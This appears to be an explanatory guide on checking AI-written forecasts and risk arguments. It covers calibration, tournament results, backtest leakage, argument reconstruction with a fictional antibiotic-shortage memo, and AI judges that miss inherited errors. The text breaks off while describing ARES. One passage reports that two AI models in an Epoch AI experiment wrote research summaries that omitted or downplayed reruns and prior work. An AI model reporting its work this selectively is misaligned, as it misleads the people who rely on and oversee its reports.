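# Checking the validity and strength of AI-generated forecasts and risk arguments

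## What is being checked, and why is a good track record not enough?

An AI-generated forecast is a probability that an AI system assigns to a future event, with a written rationale explaining how it reached that number. A risk argument is usually longer and consists of a chain of claims ending in the probability of some harm, such as a pandemic within ten years or a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic build systems that write such forecasts. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, and its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints the three companies' probabilities and reasoning beside experts' estimates.

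Reviewing an AI-generated forecast or risk argument means checking whether its reasons support the number it gives. This is different from checking whether the system that wrote it is usually right, which has recently become much easier than checking the reasoning.

### What the document contains

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Some philanthropists had just started Intercept, a project to end respiratory infections. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8 in credits.

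The rationale has the usual parts, starting with a question that sets a threshold and a date. The evidence provides the premises, or claims taken as given: more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine efforts have failed, and a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant drop in infections. The system then derives intermediate claims, or steps, from these premises: the project will struggle to get a product through trials and into mass use by 2040, and few people will bother with a daily nasal spray against a mild illness. The rationale ends with the forecast of 7%.

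The rationale describes a chain of requirements that must all hold at once but gives none of them a probability, so it doesn't explain why the answer is 7% rather than 2% or 20%. It also lists the lack of a routine US count of colds as an obstacle, because a halving would be hard to demonstrate. That matters a great deal if the question is about published statistics, but is irrelevant if it is about how often people fall ill. Alexander also put the question to a human superforecaster (someone with one of the best records at predicting world events), who gave 5–10% depending on an ambiguity in the wording. Preseen's system gave 8.8%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though all of them could have made the same mistake with the same public evidence.

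### The terms a reviewer needs

Suppose a city has rationed water in 4 of the last 20 summers. The base rate, how often something has happened in comparable past cases, is 20%. A reviewer is about to read a memo predicting rationing this year. If she knows nothing else, she might use 20% as her prior, the probability she gives the claim before reading the argument for it. Her prior should be lower than the base rate if she knows that the city opened a second reservoir last autumn.

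Suppose also that 5 of the 20 summers followed a dry winter, and that the city rationed in 3 of those 5. The conditional probability of rationing given a dry winter, written P(rationing given dry winter), is then 60%. Swapping the two events changes the probability: the city has rationed 4 times, 3 of them after a dry winter, so P(dry winter given rationing) is 75%.

One argument that the city will ration water this summer is that it rations whenever its reservoir is below a fifth of capacity on 1 June, and the reservoir will be below a fifth this 1 June. This argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It is sound only if the premises are true, and the second premise is itself a forecast. Most forecasting arguments are more like this one: the winter was dry, and the city has rationed after three of five dry winters, so it will ration this summer. That argument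 is invalid because both premises could be true and the conclusion false, for example if June is wet. It still has some strength, which is how probable the premises make the conclusion when they do not guarantee it. Here that probability is around 60%, based on only five cases. A review that only called such arguments invalid would be poor, because almost no forecast could pass it.

Calibration and the Brier score describe a forecaster's record. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not; a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Lower is better. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the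 expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term comes from the randomness of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what she believes.

A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who says 20% every summer in the rationing city is calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one summer from another. Conversely, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that an overconfident forecaster can still earn a good Brier score by separating the events that happen from those that don't.

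### How accurate AI forecasters are

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, provides the most direct comparison between bots and people. Metaculus picks ten professional forecasters for their track records, and they answer the same questions as the bots, which do not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus also chooses the ten best bots on a separate set of questions and pools their forecasts into a team. On a yes-or-no question, the team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it, so a score of zero is a tie.

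| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the closest result so far. Its p-value means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100, but it does not prove that the bots and professionals are equally good. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a spring interval, computed from 99 questions, that still included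 a professional lead of almost five points.

In the summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. These figures are more useful to a reviewer than the parity result. That result was for a pooled team of selected systems, so it doesn't show that a memo from whichever model was available is as reliable.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar evidence. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and superforecasters. The one-sided p-value against equal accuracy was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The main weakness, which the institute acknowledges,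 is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage prediction-market prices. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest here, but its objection is fair.

Wang and Deng's team at Raven Labs tested agents built on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, the best three agents scored slightly above the market. Across all 287 questions, even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and on about a quarter of the questions the agents did worse on average than that constant. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster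 who always said 75% would do worse than the constant on a quarter of the questions, so the last figure is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The agents' written reasoning is more informative. Wang and colleagues traced failures to agents that preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, followed a public consensus that proved wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. A reader can catch errors like these in the rationale before the outcome is known and the forecast can be scored.

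de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen and thinks AI agents are now close to human performance, lists similar faults: the agents sometimes misapply probability, and they are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

### When a past test leaks the answer

FutureEval and ForecastBench ask about events that have not happened yet. Many other accuracy claims come from backtests, in which researchers ask a system questions that have already resolved, restrict it to information from before some past date, and score its forecasts immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows how easily later information gets into these tests.

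A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, was restricted to pages from January to September of that year. One result, dated 14 January 2024, highlighted the prize, even though the Nobel committee did not announce it until October. Websites update pages without changing the date, and search engines filter by that date. A system being backtested on that year's prize would have read the answer and been credited with predicting it.

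Even when search results contain no later information, a system can sometimes infer the answer to a past question from the date of the test. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and includes it because the answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. A system with the test date can infer this without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that such timing revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of one published question set and at least 10% of another. A model's training data can also include information about events after its stated cutoff.

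Newer backtests are more careful. Wang's team combined an archive of pages captured before the question date with live search, and had a language model screen the live pages for later information without seeing the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the team had 3,087 of the pages screened again with more effort, only 14 contained later information that the first screening had missed. So a backtest can be decent evidence, but a reviewer who sees an accuracy figure in a vendor's brochure should still ask whether the questions were open when the system answered them.

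### Where there is no score

Even a perfect track record covers only the kinds of question that resolve. Nobody can score the forecast about colds until 2040. A forecast of human extinction this century is even harder to score, because if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. Evidence about long-term forecasts arrives slowly. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025 and that the two groups did about equally well on them. Similar accuracy over three years gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

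Errors in forecasts of rare events are hard to detect from a track record, even over short periods. By the formula above, saying 3% when the true chance is 1% worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0004 per question, far too little to notice in a tournament of a hundred questions. But in a decision about a catastrophe, the same error triples the estimated risk.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used simulated worlds in which the true probabilities could be measured. They paused a city-building game, asked 24 models about its future, and then replayed the game from the same point 1,000 times to see how often each event happened. On events with a true chance of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%, every model guessed too high, with mean forecasts from 5% to 30%. Some of this overshoot was unavoidable, because the researchers picked the questions for their low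 true chance, which the models could not know, and any imperfect forecaster will guess too high on a set chosen that way. They also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, and more capable models overshot less. But the same selection counts against a plain base rate taken from other simulated cities, and eight of the 24 models failed to beat it. In a strategy game based on *Civilization*, fifteen failed. Good tournament results on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence that a 10% chance of disaster in a risk argument is accurate, and weaker still if the 10% depends on a conditional forecast, another known weak point.

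### Forecasting AI itself

Many risk arguments rest on a premise about how fast AI will improve, and good forecasters have a poor record on this question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for a feat of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems,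 by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September.

One event that happens after being given a 5% chance proves little, since about one in twenty such events should happen. The run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd attributes much of his early error to not knowing whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress shows up in benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Either mistake can cause errors in a dozen benchmark forecasts at once.

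Not all forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 and found most of them close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The scenario *AI 2027*, which described a very rapid takeoff, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measured progress at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, and later at about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. A reviewer therefore has to check which trend a premise about AI progress extends, and why, because a standard adjustment for speed can't correct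 errors that run in both directions.

### Three different verdicts

A reviewer may judge that the conclusion is wrong, that the argument is bad, or that the numerical estimate is inaccurate. People often confuse these judgments, but each needs its own evidence.

"The conclusion is wrong" is a claim about the world. FutureSearch concluded that colds are unlikely to halve by 2040. To reject that conclusion, a reviewer needs some reason to think a halving is likely, such as a spray that works against most cold viruses and has done well in a large trial. Faults in the rationale are not enough. Even if colds do halve, a forecast of 7% may still have been reasonable, because things with a 7% chance happen about seven times in a hundred.

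To call an argument bad is to say that its reasons don't properly support its conclusion. The system may have misread the ultraviolet trial, for example, or counted the lack of national statistics against a question that was really about illness. The conclusion then loses whatever support those reasons gave it, but it may still be true. Half a century of work has produced no cold vaccine, and that is reason enough to bet against a halving without reading the system's rationale.

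A reviewer who says "the number is off" isn't disputing the reasons or their direction. The reviewer may accept every obstacle on the list and still put the chance at 3% instead of 7%. Both figures mean "unlikely", but the difference matters to a donor who will fund the project at anything above 5%. A good track record helps most with this verdict, since a calibrated system's 7% deserves some weight before anyone has read the reasons. But the donor can't use the track record to work out how to revise the 7% when a spray passes its first trial, because that depends on how much of the doubt was about the spray.

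## How is a long argument split into claims, and how are its premises tested?

A reviewer has to split a forecast's argument into separate claims to find out how much of the doubt about the forecast comes from each reason. Textbooks on critical thinking call this argument reconstruction. The reviewer writes down the conclusion, the claims the author gives for it, and the claims the author relied on without stating them.

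Here is a fictional example. A hospital group asks an AI system about the supply of an injectable antibiotic and receives this memo:

> The chance of a national shortage within two years is 6%. One plant makes 70% of the country's supply. The regulator sent it a warning letter in March, and 6 of 12 comparable plants halted production within two years of such a letter. The plant's owner is also heavily in debt. The chance of a halt is 0.5. According to a trade newsletter, both rival makers are running close to capacity, so if the plant halts, the chance that they cannot fill the gap is 0.6. Hospitals and wholesalers hold four months of stock. If the plant halts and the rivals cannot fill the gap, the chance that stocks run out is 0.5. The regulator approved emergency imports quickly in the last shortage. If all three happen, the chance that it does not approve them in time is 0.4.

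The 6% is the product of the four probabilities.

### Writing the argument out

The reviewer starts by restating the conclusion so that a future observation could settle it. "Shortage" has at least two meanings. A regulator might list a drug as short as soon as manufacturers cannot meet their orders, even if hospitals still have months of stock. By that standard, the last two steps, about stocks and imports, are unnecessary, and the chance of a shortage is 30% by the memo's own figures. Those steps only make sense if a shortage means that hospitals cannot get the drug, so she writes: "Before the end of 2028, hospitals across the country will be unable to get the drug for at least 30 days in a row." She chose the 30 days herself, and she should ask the hospital group whether a shorter gap would harm patients.

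She then lists the claims one per line, marks each as a premise or a step, and notes how removing it would affect the argument.

| Claim | Kind | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The plant makes 70% of supply | Premise | Needed: rivals could easily fill a small gap |
| The regulator sent a warning letter in March | Premise | Needed for the chance of a halt |
| 6 of 12 comparable plants halted | Premise | Needed for the chance of a halt |
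| The owner is heavily in debt | Premise | Extra reason for a halt |
| The plant halts (0.5) | Step | Needed |
| Both rivals are close to capacity | Premise | Needed for the next step |
| Rivals cannot fill the gap (0.6) | Step | Needed |
| There are four months of stock | Premise | Needed for the next step |
| Stocks run out (0.5) | Step | Needed |
| The regulator approved imports quickly last time | Premise | Needed for the next step |
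| The regulator does not approve imports in time (0.4) | Step | Needed |

The 0.5 probability of a halt comes from the count of 12 plants, so it doesn't change if the owner turns out to be solvent. But it has no basis if the warning letter went to a different plant. A reviewer who doesn't mark which claims the estimate depends on can waste time refuting one that doesn't affect it.

This chain of events needs all four steps, but a shortage could also happen by other routes. A contaminated ingredient could stop all three makers at once, or an epidemic could double demand while every plant runs normally. The other-route probability is the probability that a shortage happens without the chain in the memo. The system treated this probability as zero when it gave 6% as the chance of a shortage.

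Some evidence suggests that judging premises one at a time works better than judging an argument whole. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students check peer reviewers' criticisms of 40 machine-learning papers. About 15% of the stated weaknesses were wrong or rested on a wrong premise. In preliminary work, annotators had disagreed about criticisms that mixed true and false premises, because each annotator decided, without saying so, which premises mattered. When language models and students both scored the separate premises, and a formula combined the scores, the models' scores agreed more closely with the students'. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, GPT-5's agreement with the students rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.12 to 0.40. These figures are still low and come from 2025 models, and the two methods aren't fully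 comparable because the students' labels changed along with the method.

To reach a right-or-wrong verdict, Ryu and colleagues counted a criticism as misinformed if any of its premises was false. That rule suits an argument that needs every premise. Applied to the drug memo, it would reject the whole argument because of a mistake about the owner's debts.

### Premises the argument leaves out

The argument "rain is forecast, so take an umbrella" relies on the unstated premise that one should take an umbrella when rain is forecast. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, use this example to explain enthymemes, arguments with some of their premises unstated. Most real arguments are enthymemes. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, ran 3,175 arguments through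 a reconstruction program built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The arguments had eight premises on average, and about 41% of the premises were unstated in the original text. The share was about 38% for ordinary AI-written arguments and 42–52% for those from the debating handbooks, debate website and newspaper column in the collection. The exact percentages deserve little weight because a model classified the premises.

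The drug memo depends on at least these unstated premises:

- The plant resembles the other 12 in whatever made half of them halt.
- The rivals cannot add shifts or production lines before stocks run out.
- Demand for the drug stays about the same.
- No shortage happens by another route.

A reviewer should add the weakest premise that makes the argument work. For example, Feng and Hunter discuss an argument that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they smell. It needs only one added premise, that odour harms the environment. When the researchers asked a model for a longer chain, it generated one in which odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage health. The person complaining about the smell had not claimed any of that, so a critic who refuted the part about health would be refuting the model's addition rather than the original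 argument.

In their 2026 paper, Ryu and colleagues turn arguments that are strong but not valid into valid ones by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". This works on any argument, however bad, so the resulting validity is no sign of quality, but it puts the whole inference into one sentence that a reviewer can examine. In a forecast, that sentence needs a probability, such as "a plant with such a letter has about an even chance of halting within two years". Without one, it becomes "plants with such letters halt", which is false. An earlier reconstruction program that the researchers tested made this kind of mistake with 81% of inductive arguments, which generalise from past cases. It also misstated premises in 44% of its reconstructions, for instance by turning "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" into "all medicines reduce cold symptoms",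 and left out an essential premise in 20%.

Language models can help with reconstruction, though most of the published tests are easier than the reviewer's job. The closest test is again in the 2026 paper, where the researchers prompted four models to reconstruct arguments, two of them both with and without a reasoning stage. Between 39% and 81% of the reconstructions were valid, and GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting did best. The researchers also built a program that sends a reconstruction back for another attempt until a logic solver accepts it, so nearly everything it produces is valid except where the original argument contains a formal fallacy. But an AI judge found GPT-5.2's reconstructions about as faithful to the original text as the program's.

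Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave twelve models passages from a philosophy encyclopedia and asked them to recover either the premises or the conclusion of an argument. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses a correct claim or adds a wrong one. Much of the loss came from listing too many claims. When told how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 0.51 to 0.66 on the premise questions, but a reviewer looking for premises a memo has left out would not know how many there are. The premises were already in the passages, so the study mostly tests whether models can find stated claims. The AI grader also agreed only moderately with a human.

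*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) tested whether adding unstated premises helps a program classify 420 pairs of statements as supporting each other, contradicting each other or unrelated. The program was right 43% of the time without the added premises, where guessing would give 33%, and 56% of the time with up to four premises written by a model. However, the model knew the correct relation when it wrote the premises, so they could have revealed the answer. In an earlier experiment, Feng and Hunter asked a model for two chains of reasoning from the same premise, one leading to the claim and one leading away from it. A model that can write both on request will produce a plausible missing premise whether or not the author had it in mind. One story in their data begins with Jane, a piano teacher, and ends with her spending the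 morning over coffee and a book. The premise "none of her students had a lesson that day" would connect the two, but it may be false, and perhaps two students came early. A reviewer has to check a premise like this against the facts, just as they would a stated one.

### Opening the sources

For each cited source, the reviewer asks whether it establishes the claim or only suggests it. The warning letter establishes its claim, because the regulator publishes such letters and this one names the plant. The newsletter article is weaker evidence. Suppose it quotes a sales manager at one of the rivals, who told a reporter in the spring that the production lines were "busy". The quote suggests that one company had little spare capacity for a few months, but it doesn't establish that both companies are close to capacity now, or that neither could add a night shift. In that case, the system stated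 as fact something its source only suggested, and then based the 0.6 on it.

Models make similar mistakes with news. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 forecasting questions from early 2025, first without outside information and then with up to ten news excerpts published before each question was created. One question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model correctly answered no without the news, but answered yes after reading headlines that described such a rise as "likely". Those headlines were about what a government might do, not what would be in force by the end of June.

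Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model gave a probability of 34%, and its explanation mentioned how few trading days remained. With excerpts about record highs and analysts' raised targets, it gave 54%. The index was not above 6,050 on that date. The model's reasoning was faulty because a few days of excited coverage mostly repeated what the index level already showed, though a single miss at 54% is not enough to show that a forecast was bad. Karkar and Chopra call this error recency bias, and they call the one in the tariff case rumour overweighting.

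They give one worked example of each failure and do not count how often either occurs. In their results, news did not reliably help. GPT-5 answered five more questions correctly with the excerpts, while GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered between three and six fewer. All four models did better on finance and three did worse on entertainment, but with only 25 questions in each category, changing a few answers could reverse most of these differences. The models are now old, but the problem with rumours persists. Raven Labs' July 2026 tests found much newer agents preferring unofficial reports to more recent official statements.

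When the reviewer corrects a premise, she also has to revisit every step that used it. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that named the wrong film director and then gave that man's date of birth as its answer. A check at the end corrected the name but did not repair the reasoning that followed from it. The paper's own system pauses the model after each paragraph, extracts the factual claims, searches for documents on each one, and corrects any errors before the model continues. The reader of a finished memo can't do that, but she can use her list of claims to find the steps that depend on a corrected premise. If the plant turns out to make 40% of the supply instead of 70%, the rivals have a smaller gap to fill and the stocks last longer, so two probabilities need revising.

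Checking every sentence still won't catch a misleading omission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a model. Neither came close to matching a recent human invention. Both reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Two write-ups of one task can't show how common such omissions are, but they do show why a reviewer should ask for the system's log as well as its sources, to see what the system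 tried and did not report.

### Terms that change their meaning

Karkar and Chopra's third kind of failure is definition drift. They asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in that month, and correctly answered yes. When given news excerpts that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and opens registration much earlier, the model took MATS to mean the trucking show and answered no.

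That paper also uses the term "confidence" inconsistently. In the share-index example, the answer is no with a confidence of 0.34, so the number must be the probability of yes. In the tariff example, the answer is also no, but the confidence is 0.85 and the text calls it high, so it must be the probability of no. The Brier scores seem to mix the two. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. A forecaster who always gives its own answer at least a 50% chance loses at most 0.25 on a correct answer and at most 1 on a wrong one. With 88% of answers correct, its score can be at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, which is below the reported 0.40. The paper's counts of right and wrong answers are therefore safer to use than its Brier scores.

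To catch this in a memo, the reviewer replaces each important term with its definition everywhere it occurs. Suppose the count of 12 plants treats any stoppage longer than a week as a "halt". The 0.5 probability of stocks running out must then be an average over all such halts, including very short ones. If the 0.5 instead assumes a closure of many months, the two probabilities do not belong in the same calculation. The final step has a similar problem because it concerns the approval of imports, but hospitals need deliveries. If shipping takes six weeks, the regulator can approve imports before stocks run out and the drug can still arrive too late.

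### Recomputing the base rate

The memo's estimated chance of a halt comes from 6 halts among 12 plants, so the reviewer should find out how the system chose those 12. If it took them from an article about drug shortages, the list will contain too many halts, because such an article would leave out plants that fixed their problems and kept running. The regulator's complete file of warning letters would not have this bias.

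She then tries other comparison classes. Suppose the records show this:

| Comparison class | Halted within two years | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All plants that make injectable drugs | 9 of 90 | 10% |
| Plants with a warning letter | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Plants with a letter about contamination | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Plants with a letter about record-keeping | 2 of 7 | 29% |

The 10% rate doesn't account for the letter, which is the most relevant thing anyone knows about the plant. Dividing the letters by subject makes sense because contamination can force a plant to close, while poor paperwork usually can't. So she reads the March letter. If it concerns record-keeping, 29% is a better starting point than 50%, but it comes from only seven plants, and one more halt among them would have made it 43%. A reasonable estimate lies between the rate for record-keeping letters and the rate for all letters.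 The rate for all letters is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 plants, and a 95% interval for 6 out of 12 runs from about 21% to 79%.

No formula selects the right reference class, so the reviewer has to divide cases by features that plausibly affect the outcome and stop when too few cases remain. If several classes are defensible, she should report the range of estimates they give. She should also check the log to see whether the system looked at several classes and kept the one that suited its conclusion, much as the models in Epoch AI's experiment kept their luckiest training runs.

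The memo's other three probabilities are not based on counts, so they are presumably the system's own estimates. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how good such estimates are by asking models for 178 statistics that nobody was likely to have published, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models answered from memory and gave a range of uncertainty. The researchers compared these answers with estimates from small random samples of the real data and concluded that a model's estimate was about as good as one based on five randomly chosen cases.

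The quality of the estimates varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini beat a five-case sample on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of those on company finance and 37% of those on salaries. Against samples of 30 cases, it won on 38%, 51% and 9% respectively. The models' stated uncertainty was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow range didn't guarantee a good estimate. These were older models without access to search, and newer systems can look up many of the figures. But for a probability like the memo's 0.4 on imports, which has one past case behind it, a five-case sample is a useful guide to how imprecise the estimate may be. For a yes-or-no event with a true rate of 50%, the standard error from five cases is about 22 percentage points. Model estimates are still useful as a starting point. When Renda's team combined o4-mini's estimates with five real cases, the result beat the five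 cases alone about 70% of the time.

### Asking what would have changed the claim

Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. For the claim that rivals cannot fill the gap, the newsletter article changes the odds like this:

odds after reading = odds before × P(article given they cannot) / P(article given they can).

Suppose a newsletter would print a remark about busy production lines 80% of the time if the rivals had no room to expand, and 60% of the time if they had room, because sales managers like to sound busy. The article then multiplies the odds that the rivals have no room by 80/60, or about 1.3. A reviewer who began at 50% should move to 57%. If the rivals had published figures showing every line booked for two years, the 60% might fall to 5%, and the same calculation would raise her estimate to 94%.

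With an AI system, the reviewer can also run the test directly, as Karkar and Chopra did by comparing answers with and without news. She can ask for the memo again without the newsletter, or with a made-up article reporting that both rivals have idle production lines. Answers vary somewhat from run to run, so she should repeat each version several times. If the figure stays at 0.6 whichever article the system reads, it did not come from the newsletter, and she still has to find its source.

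## Does each step follow from the ones before it?

Checking the premises doesn't settle whether the steps built on them follow. Suppose the hospital group gets the log of the system that wrote the drug memo, and finds this reasoning behind the 0.5 chance that stocks run out:

> Both rival makers are running close to capacity. They therefore cannot make any more of the drug. While the plant is shut, the country will lack 70% of its usual supply. Four months of stock will therefore last a little under six months.

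The first sentence misstates its source, since the newsletter only quoted a sales manager at one of the rivals. The second is a bad inference, because a factory near capacity can often add a night shift. The last two sentences contain inherited errors. They follow from what comes before, and the arithmetic is right (4 ÷ 0.7 is about 5.7), but they rely on the claim that the rivals can't add any supply. If the rivals could cover half the missing supply, the stock would last more than eleven months.

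*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same errors with algebra. A model has to solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 but copies the fraction as 3/5. It then derives 5x = 9x − 20, although the miscopied equation gives 5x = 9x − 21. Finally, it concludes that x = 5. This last step looks right because it follows from 5x = 9x − 20, but the correct answer is 14.

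An inherited error can be corrected by fixing the earlier mistake and recalculating. It helps to list each inherited error under the mistake that caused it, so that the drug log is recorded as having two faults with consequences rather than four separate faults.

### Why a judge misses inherited errors

A language model can automate this check, but if it is given the whole chain and asked which steps are wrong, it can use early mistakes as evidence for later steps because they are presented as facts. In one of You and colleagues' tests, the model judging the steps had a list of made-up rules, each allowing one symbol to be derived from another. It rejected step 7, which used a rule that was not on the list, but gave full marks to step 8, which applied a rule that was on the list to the result of step 7.

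Fluent reasoning can make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to factual questions, first without the reasoning that produced them and then with it. Only 23% of the answers were correct. A judge built on the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of them when given the answers alone and 88% when also given the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning began by placing a song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent account of who appeared in its video. Stronger judges often did better with the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from accepting 43% of the answers to 19%. But when a better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

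Tu's team also ran the test on school arithmetic, where 94% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B's judgments matched the truth 75% of the time without the reasoning and 95% of the time with it, but with the reasoning it accepted 99% of the answers. A reviewer should therefore ask how many wrong steps a checker rejects, because its overall accuracy may be a poor measure of that.

AI judges also fill in missing premises themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that derived a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule connecting them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because the missing rule was easy to guess. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a forecast offers many more opportunities for it. For example, a judge may draw on background knowledge that drug factories often struggle to expand and miss that the memo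 never argued for this.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful human labels. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in AI solutions to olympiad problems, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The researchers scored AI checkers by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a checker that accepts everything scores zero. GPT-5 scored 86 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 scored 25. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones.

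Pandit and colleagues also compared ways of getting a model to find the first error. When they had the model judge every step and took the first one it rejected, GPT-5 scored 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63, up from 70 and 52 when they asked for the first error directly. Several weaker models did worse with the step-by-step method. Letting one open model reason for longer improved its results, but taking a majority vote over several quick checks barely helped.

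### Scoring a step only on supported claims

ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), a method by You et al., limits how much a doubtful claim can support later ones. It uses an entailment model, which returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a list of claims supports a further claim. In their experiments, the entailment model was a language model that chose among seven labels, from "very likely" (1.0) through "neutral" (0.5) to "very unlikely" (0).

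One run of ARES goes through the chain in order:

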